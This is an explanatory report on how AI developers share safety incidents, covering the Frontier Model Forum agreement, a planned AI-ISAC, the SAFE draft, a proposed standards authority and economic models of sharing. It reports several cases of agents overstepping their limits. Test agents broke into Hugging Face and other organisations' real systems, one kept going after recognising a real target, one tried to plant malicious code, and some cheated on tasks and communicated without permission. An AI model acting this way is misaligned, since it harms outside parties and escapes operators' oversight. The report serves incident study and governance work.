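# Incident-sharing bodies among AI developers and their separation from politics and commerce

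## What incident sharing is, and how it differs from reporting and response

Incident sharing means that AI developers tell one another about security flaws, dangerous model capabilities, and events in which a model caused harm or nearly did. Developers have begun to set up organisations to do this. A central question is how far to keep these organisations apart from commercial rivalry, regulators and disputes between states.

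In July 2026, a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) left a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. Other developers then had to ask whether their own models had done something similar. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, and it urged other laboratories to search too.

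### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or crossed a limit set for the system. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but someone stopped it or it happened to do no harm.

The border between the two is less firm than it sounds. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, keeps the word "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains. The same op-ed describes a case that shows how much turns on this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source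 project, and the project's maintainer refused it. Investigators found no resulting harm. On the OECD's terms that is a hazard. On a definition that looks at limits crossed, it could well be an incident. (The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is no failure rate for products on sale.)

Safety specialists value near misses because there can be many for each disaster, and each one shows which safeguards worked. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a run of close calls can show what repeatedly comes near to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. With enough reports, an analyst could see which safeguards catch which failures, and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. For AI, this has mostly not happened yet. The OECD's monitor collects cases from the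 news, which seldom covers failures confined to private tests. A near miss has no injured party to publicise it, so outsiders usually learn of one only if the developer discloses it.

Even within one company, knowledge of an incident can fail to reach the people who need it. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant, and testing resumed before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

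### Three activities that people confuse

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of 12 May, uses four dimensions to distinguish between sharing, reporting and response, which are often treated as the same thing. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

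| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several directions | One direction, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
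| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties |

Information sharing needs no triggering event. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust, since each party shares in the expectation of getting something back. Incident reporting starts when an event meets written criteria, and the duty to report generally comes from a law, a regulation or an agreement. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a US Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident. Incident response means containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering, often before anyone knows exactly what happened.

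The Hugging Face case involved all three activities to different degrees, and response came first. According to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the culprit. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later. OpenAI then stopped the test runs, quarantined the main model, brought in outside advisers and told Hugging Face. Warning a victim is part of response, though it can look like reporting, because the victim has damage to contain.

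Reporting, in the strict sense, would mean OpenAI formally notifying an authority. The US government was still developing a dedicated process for this in October. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force that month put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way for laboratories to notify federal officials of breaches and other incidents.

Sharing happened when the news reached Anthropic and changed what it did. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and names that disclosure as the reason. This was a rough form of sharing because it came after the harm and through a public announcement, whereas the Forum intends a steady exchange before harm occurs.

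The Forum's brief also warns that the three can undermine one another. If a firm's contribution to a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, the firm will rationally say less there. A duty to report does not provide people able to act on the reports. A short deadline also produces unreliable reports if the form assumes that the firm already knows the root cause. The July case supports this last point. OpenAI published its full technical explanation on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure, and no notice filed within 72 hours could have included it.

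The division between mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing becomes contentious over near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers bury serious signals and discourage firms from volunteering early warnings. According to Hoefer, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses. The Forum's advice warrants some caution because a wider duty would bind its own members, but the danger of flooding an agency with trivial reports is real. The brief gives no figure for how many near misses developers now volunteer, so it is hard to say what a mandate would put at risk.

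Cybersecurity has organisations for each of these jobs. Firms in one industry exchange security information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). A computer emergency response team (CERT) is the technical group that handles security incidents for a country or an organisation. The table's columns describe functions, and one organisation can perform several. A national CERT, for example, may take in reports and send out warnings as well as help with the clean-up. The term "sharing body" covers any organisation that receives safety information from several developers and passes it on under agreed rules. The Frontier Model Forum is a sharing body that performs only the function in the first column. In slides for a government workshop two days after its brief, it stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

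### Control incidents, and why there is no patch

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train and test advanced agents. Their document names a category of event, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the term does not indicate how intelligent the system is. Federal agencies now use it in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes.

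National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to set the task's scope or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a web page. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

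A security incident is usually understood as a threat to a system. The definition from an earlier CISA exercise with industry, quoted by SecurityWeek, concerned threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system and the systems connected to it. In a control incident, by contrast, the AI is the source of the danger, and it may be working perfectly. Hoefer's example is a Claude model tasked with filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Nobody had hacked anything, the department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

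Some cases are hard to classify. In the three break-ins that Anthropic found, the instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and had set no limit on where to look for the answer. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims, so one could call the actions instructed. Yet in one case the model recognised that its target was real and carried on, which looks like a breach of an implicit limit. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of a security vendor, objects that the definition sorts events by cause and the practices address the laboratories, while the affected companies have to clean up whatever the cause was. That is a fair complaint about response, but another developer trying to learn from an incident mostly wants to know its cause.

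A control incident can also be quite small. The twenty stray visa forms, for example, fall far short of what researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, call "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

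Engineers have an established process for sharing information about software vulnerabilities, but it suits control incidents poorly. Somebody finds a flaw in a product and tells the maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and a public notice lists the version users should install. The notice can be short because all users run the same code and the same fix works for all of them. OpenAI followed this process for one part of the July incident when it told JFrog about a flaw in a JFrog tool that the agents had misused.

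The agents' conduct was another matter. OpenAI traced it to four patterns:

- cheating on tasks to score higher;
- persisting at tasks that seemed impossible;
- communicating without permission;
- taking on goals from one another.

Neither JFrog nor Anthropic can patch any of that. Anthropic has no copy of OpenAI's model and trains its own models with its own methods. But Anthropic could search its own records, and OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to do so and a rough idea of where to look. The search turned up a different cause, a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm about whether the test machines had internet access.

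Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because the same model may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents raised this problem, and added that cutting off one machine may not stop an agent with access to several services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, as a result, NIST is considering splitting its main response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

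So a useful notice of a control incident has to be something like a case history. The Eurasia Review op-ed lists what it should contain:

- the agent's assignment and the tools it had;
- what it did beyond the assignment, and the evidence for that;
- how the operator detected and contained it;
- any effect on outsiders;
- the conditions under which work resumed.

It also asks for a clear line between what investigators observed and what they suppose the agent intended.

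### Channels and insulation

A frank case history can show what failed, when the company found out and what its staff knew at the time. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor could use this information as readily as a colleague could. The Forum claims, without offering data, that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The July case is slight evidence against this, since Anthropic learned OpenAI's news from an unprotected public statement. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, which put pressure on OpenAI to speak, and a company with a near miss that outsiders haven't noticed is under no such pressure.

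The facts of an incident can pass through a technical channel or a political one. Engineers or security teams use a technical channel to diagnose and fix a problem. Governments or officials use a political channel to assign responsibility, reassure, negotiate or threaten. If an AI agent under test in one country gets into a hospital's computers in another, the engineers need to know which accounts it used and whether it is still inside. The officials want to know whether anyone intended it and what they should demand. Both groups need much the same facts, but engineers will share less if they expect their answers to be used in a diplomatic protest.

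Insulation is the set of rules and structures that keep a technical channel working, and prevent its contents from being used for other purposes, while its parties are in dispute. A channel can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Messages may continue but end up being used in a lawsuit, or the contents may be safe only because the parties have stopped sending messages. Two common tools help prevent the contents from being used for other purposes. De-identification removes from a report whatever shows who sent it or whom it concerns. A safe harbour is a legal promise that nobody will use information given in good faith against the giver in stated ways. Neither requires secrecy about the incident itself, and under the October practices developers should tell affected parties, the agencies and, where appropriate, the public.

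A sharing body might need insulation from commercial rivalry, from regulators and domestic politics, and from conflict between states. A company that learned of a competitor's failure through the body would be allowed to use the knowledge to make its own systems safer, but not to win customers. A warning to other developers would not become the basis for a fine, a lawsuit or a hostile hearing. Engineers in two countries could keep warning each other while their governments traded accusations or sanctions.

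## The existing and proposed bodies

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange among six AI developers. Three other bodies were not yet operating when their sponsors last described them: a US government centre, a reporting scheme from an alliance of technology firms, and a standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. They differ in who may join, what members share and what recipients may do with it. Those rules largely determine whether a firm's disclosures could be used in a rival's sales pitch or a lawsuit.

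### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share such information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed. It also tried a simpler form of sharing. After Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on security threats, the Forum briefed researchers at the other firms on the main lessons.

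The agreement allows firms to share information they would not publish. It is voluntary, all six members signed it, and at first only members could take part. Every member is a US company or belongs to one. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither xAI nor Nvidia has joined.

Members may share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as new jailbreaks or ways of poisoning the data that a model learns from;
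- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The agreement has no separate category for incidents. The Forum defines threats as attacks on a model, which excludes attacks that a model carries out. OpenAI could probably have told the other members about the Hugging Face break-in under capabilities, which include autonomy and offensive hacking. But much of what made that case instructive was how people at OpenAI handled it, including the early warning that didn't reach its leaders in time, and this is neither a flaw in a model nor a capability. The agreement therefore seems better suited to sharing facts about models than case histories.

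The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that under a vague mandate, members may be overwhelmed with items that have no clear use, or a warning may never reach the people who most need it because nobody is responsible for receiving it. With three defined categories, the Forum can bring together the teams at different firms who work on the same risk.

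The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats and profiling attackers;
- safety-specific model development, for example generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap;
- preparing incident response plans;
- evaluating models;
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks;
- safety research;
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures;
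- monitoring for odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse;
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the firm's own systems.

Most of the entries limit the use to safety and security. A firm that learned of a rival's weakness could therefore check its own model for the same problem, but using the weakness in a sales presentation would fall outside the list. The line is harder to draw for model development, because a firm that trains its model to resist jailbreaks a rival has collected also gets a more robust product, which customers will pay for.

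The evidence that the exchange works comes from the Forum itself. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions about subjects such as biology or computer security that could serve either honest research or an attack. In May, the Forum said the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

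Neither account names an improvement or gives any figures. Outsiders would want to know how many items the firms exchanged, how many firms contributed and how quickly a warning travelled, and to see at least one example of a safeguard that changed as a result. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the subject, lists three publications: the 2025 announcement, the February update and the May brief. None of them contains those figures, the text of the agreement, any deadline for passing on a warning, or the penalty for a member that misuses what it receives. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold details of a jailbreak but a poor reason to withhold a total. The claims may well be true, since six rivals presumably wouldn't keep a channel going if they got nothing from it, but outsiders can't check them.

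In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. It also planned more channels to governments and a way to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. By May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and had not named any new participants. Admitting more firms would bring in more observations, but each existing member would have to trust more companies with information about its weaknesses.

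### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, or AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive names three intended hosts: the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They would promote the sharing of AI security threat information across critical infrastructure such as power, water and finance.

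The AI information-sharing center would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of a single sector, because the government regards AI security as a problem for every sector. Cybersecurity Dive expects AI companies to use it to share threat information and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to new phishing methods, autonomous malware or weaknesses in AI models. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* lists incident reports among the information that companies and agencies would exchange.

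An AI-ISAC's warnings would therefore reach further than the Forum's do. If a developer finds that its model can break into a power station's control software, the finding reaches five other developers under the Forum's agreement, while an AI-ISAC could pass it to the power company.

On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, told an industry conference that a draft memo on how to set up the centre was still making its way through the government. He said "a couple of different options" were under consideration and could not give a launch date. Because the memo was unsettled, membership, permitted uses and deadlines were also undecided.

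The government centre was delayed partly because Andersen, according to Nextgov, did not want it to be too similar to existing private groups. He also wanted to get the design right so that industry would feel no need to build "a separate, parallel group" later. But the Forum's agreement was already ten months old when he spoke, and six months later another industry alliance proposed its own scheme.

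How government and industry would share leadership was also unsettled, which matters a good deal for the centre's insulation. With DHS in the lead, a developer's warning would go straight to the government. CISA, part of DHS, was also preparing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents, so a company might reasonably wonder whether a tip to the centre could later be used as evidence that it had failed to file a report.

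### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 August, it published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

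The alliance had more than 120 member organisations by then. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, alongside companies such as Visa, Uber and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, Cybersecurity Dive reported, although their agents had caused the incidents that prompted the SAFE draft. The alliance also campaigns for open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* presents them as the foundation of security. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, which may help explain their absence, though the Linux Foundation promises that SAFE would treat open and proprietary systems alike.

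SAFE would be open to a much wider group than the Forum: developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident in which an AI system did any of these things:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation;
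- breached confidential information;
- went on probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

They would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

Under the draft, a member would have to report an incident regardless of anyone's intent, even if the AI system had believed that its surroundings were simulated. That wording would cover Anthropic's three break-ins. The federal definition of a control incident requires the model's actions to be "uninstructed", but nobody would need to settle that question under SAFE because its triggers depend mostly on what happened to the outside party.

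Those triggers are also imprecise. The twenty stray visa applications went through a public web form, and it is debatable whether using a public form can count as unauthorised access. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in May was the warning that mattered, but it would probably have counted as a near miss at most if nothing outside the company had yet been harmed.

As evidence, members would have to preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its calls to software tools, and the permissions and credentials it held. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared this to a flight recorder. In his comparison, the recorder is the "harness", the software that connects a model to tools and can monitor everything the agent does.

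The draft sets a series of deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisations |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
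| Within 90 days | Gives an update on the repairs |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on Monday, 20 July. If the reporting period had started that day, SAFE would have expected a confidential report by Friday, 24 July, and a preliminary public one by 19 August. OpenAI went public on 21 July and published its full technical account on 26 August, so it would have met the first deadline and could have met the second with a shorter document. The schedule also partly answers the Forum's objection to short deadlines, because the early report need not explain the root cause. The confidential report would matter more when a company finds something in its own logs that no outsider has noticed.

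In the Forum's terms, SAFE is a hybrid. It has the triggers and deadlines of incident reporting, and what its drafters call a duty to report, but joining is voluntary and the reports go to a private body whose purpose is learning. SAFE would search the reports for safeguards that fail repeatedly at different companies, then recommend shared controls. The Linux Foundation suggests it could also publish reusable tests, model configurations and rules for detecting bad behaviour. The Forum lets members see sensitive material and restricts how they use it, whereas SAFE would keep the raw reports confidential and share the lessons with everyone.

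That confidentiality would often be brief, because competitors, regulators and the victims' lawyers can read a member's preliminary report within a month if it is published on schedule. According to Axios, the draft offers no safe harbour to companies that disclose damaging details. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same records that members preserve for the exchange.

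The alliance is counting on security teams, who already share information about attackers, to take part anyway. Julien Soriano, another vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But he spoke a week after publication, and the two developers with the most to disclose were not members. It is also easier for a firm to tell others about a criminal who attacked it than to tell them that its own product attacked someone else.

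A further difficulty is who would hold the reports. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings, with government agencies invited as "non-controlling observers". SAFE's drafters modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's critique, accepts the comparison but notes that NASA is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor runs one. SAFE has no equivalent, since the participating organisations would be at its centre. A developer would have to trust that its report would not reach competitors, suppliers or customers in the same exchange.

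In early September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as an open request for comments.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a body with a different main purpose. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. By mid-September OpenAI had confirmed it was developing the idea with the other two companies, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

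The companies first wanted federal oversight. When a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration, they decided to go ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working title is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), where "frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cautions that her outlet had not verified them. OpenAI has confirmed the cooperation but not the body's design.

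A fuller summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives SAFA four jobs:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

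The plan covers incidents, but these accounts do not describe an exchange that would receive reports, study them and warn other developers. SAFA might define what counts as an incident and what a report must contain, and leave the reports themselves to the Forum or a government agency. Unless its founders add an exchange, SAFA would set standards that affect sharing without handling the reports itself. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about AI accidents. Transparent reporting to the public is close to the opposite of a confidential exchange, though an industry could have both.

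Most of the rest is undecided. The working group had discussed names for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead it. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Few people understand these models, so SAFA would have trouble finding experts with no ties to its founders or the government. Its members had not agreed on whether it should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Stan adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

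Membership is the most contentious question. 李 reports that the founders did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold. Smaller competitors fear that the largest firms will write rules to keep them out, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

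The two industry projects have different backers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which stayed out of the alliance behind SAFE, are founding SAFA. Nvidia helped to draft SAFE, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the federal body that SAFA's founders originally wanted, according to 李. If both projects go ahead, a company such as Microsoft could face different definitions of an incident from SAFE and SAFA, in addition to any legal requirements.

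### Researchers' proposals

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that flaws in AI systems often go unreported because outside testers lack legal protection and there is no system for distributing what they find. The paper, published in March 2025, the same month as the Forum's agreement, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, contract language to protect researchers who act in good faith, and rewards for those who find flaws. It also recommended a central organisation to sort incoming reports and coordinate them among everyone affected.

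The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how flaw reporting works in practice. Developers often keep several inboxes for different kinds of report, and even experienced researchers may not know which one to use, so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Organisations ask for different information, classify harms in incompatible ways and have different rules about what they may pass on. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies has to start a new report for each company. In response, the initiative built its own reporting system.

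The Forum's agreement allows a member that receives the jailbreak to pass it to the other five, but it gives the person who found it no way to take part. SAFE's draft invites independent researchers to participate. However, its triggers concern what agents do to other people's systems, so a jailbreak that somebody discovers in an ordinary chat would not clearly qualify.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for dedicated bodies in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, held a workshop, and had the participants rank areas of work. "Information and incident sharing" ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The agenda calls for dedicated, trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons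 across laboratories, wider industry and government. The Forum's agreement, which had been in force for over a year when the agenda appeared in July 2026, connects only laboratories.

Sharing ranked lower, at sixth, when the participants considered how much security each area would add for the effort. An open library of security guidance ranked first, and plans for responding to incidents ranked third.

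These rankings are the opinions of a small group that did not measure the effect of any existing exchange. The authors also declare conflicts of interest. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Incident sharing is not among the recommendations they flag as good for their own businesses, so its ranking is less suspect than some of the others. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

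### Comparison

| | Forum agreement | AI-ISAC | SAFE | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Six developers; the Forum plans to admit others | Undecided; probably AI companies and infrastructure operators | Open to developers, deployers, suppliers, researchers and infrastructure operators; OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the alliance in August 2026 | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders |
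| What members share | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports | Incidents involving AI agents and certain near misses | No exchange in the reported plan; SAFA would write rules for incident reports |
| What recipients may do | Nine uses, all for safety and security | Undecided | Raw reports stay confidential; anyone may use the published guidance | Not in the reported plan |
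| Who governs | The Forum, an industry body | DHS in the lead, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director; industry's role unsettled | Independent governance that no vendor controls; governments observe | The industry, without government oversight |
| Deadlines | None made public | Undecided | Four business days for a confidential report, 30 days for a preliminary public one, 90 days for an update on repairs | Not in the reported plan |
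| How far it has got | In force since March 2025; only the Forum vouches for its results | Draft memo in February 2026, with no launch date | Draft open for comment in early September 2026 | Founders hope to launch by early 2027 |

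## Why competing firms share or withhold

A firm in a sharing body still has to decide whether to report each incident to its competitors. The reporting firm bears the burden, while the others get most of the benefit. Economists began to model this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to set up ISACs. Their models concern security breaches at ordinary companies, but an AI developer that finds something embarrassing in its test logs faces a similar choice.

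### Free-riding

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each protect one set of data. Firm 1 chooses its security spending to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are what firms 1 and 2 spend, and θ₂ is the proportion of firm 2's security knowledge that it passes on. P is firm 1's chance of a breach, which falls as either x₁ or θ₂x₂ rises, and L is what a breach would cost firm 1.

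Suppose first that the sharing body can force both firms to share. In the simplest version of the model, knowledge from the other firm substitutes for a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend 10 without sharing, and each passes on half of what it knows, both end up spending about 6.7 for the protection that 10 used to buy. Sharing lowers the cost of security but doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of a breach. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, although its total costs fall.

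When the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither firm would change on its own, is for both to share nothing. This happens even though sharing has no direct cost in the model, such as lawsuits or damage to reputation. When firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can spend less on security, and then firm 2 has less knowledge to share in return. Each firm would prefer to share nothing and rely on the other's work, which economists call free-riding.

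Gordon and colleagues also assume that a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach. They acknowledge that customers may switch to the firm from its rival, and that this alone would give the firm a reason to withhold information. They leave this effect out to show that sharing can fail without it.

One proposed remedy is a payment scheme in which the sharing body charges each of two firms for the other's actual losses and pays it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the other would expect if both behaved ideally. Each firm then cares about its rival's breaches as much as its own, and the payments cancel out on average if both behave ideally. But the body would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. That looks infeasible for AI incidents, particularly near misses, which cause no loss to measure.

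Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

### When sharing pays for competitors

A later model allows for some sharing because it accounts for customers and prices. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two firms with similar products. The firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set their prices.

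Sharing has a "leakage cost" in this model because the more a firm reveals to the exchange, the more likely the information is to get out and drive customers away. This cost reflects real cases. In January 2003 a security company, NGSS, accused the government-sponsored reporting centre CERT of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties, and later cut ties with it. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

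Customers trust a firm more when they know it is learning from a competitor's experience. This trust goes to the firm that receives the information, but the sender also benefits through higher prices. A competitor with more confident customers can charge more and has less reason to start a price war, which allows the sender to charge more as well.

It follows that firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because that is when price wars hurt most, and that large firms share more than small ones, because the gain from sharing grows with sales. If one firm shares more, the other does too, so a firm that commits first will share more than it otherwise would to draw its competitor in.

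These results depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. If sharing reduces demand for the other firm's product, neither firm shares anything. If security costs rise with sales, sharing may lower the competitor's costs and let it undercut the sender, which weakens the incentive to share. Some of an AI developer's safety costs probably work this way, because monitoring a model takes computing power for every query. Customers also have to notice that firms share and reward them for it, but they can see little of a confidential exchange.

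Even when sharing is profitable, firms share less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose find that a sharing body could improve on this by coordinating its members' choices, but they warn that members might use the same meetings to fix prices. They want legislation that allows this coordination but prevents price fixing.

### Repeated exchange

Neither model allows a firm to punish a competitor that stops contributing. In a continuing exchange, though, a firm that withholds information may receive less from the others later.

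Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, model the choice to share or withhold among any number of equal firms. In each round, a firm either discloses everything or conceals something. In their simplest case, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. L covers staff time, lost reputation, and the customers the firm might have won if an attack had hit its competitor.

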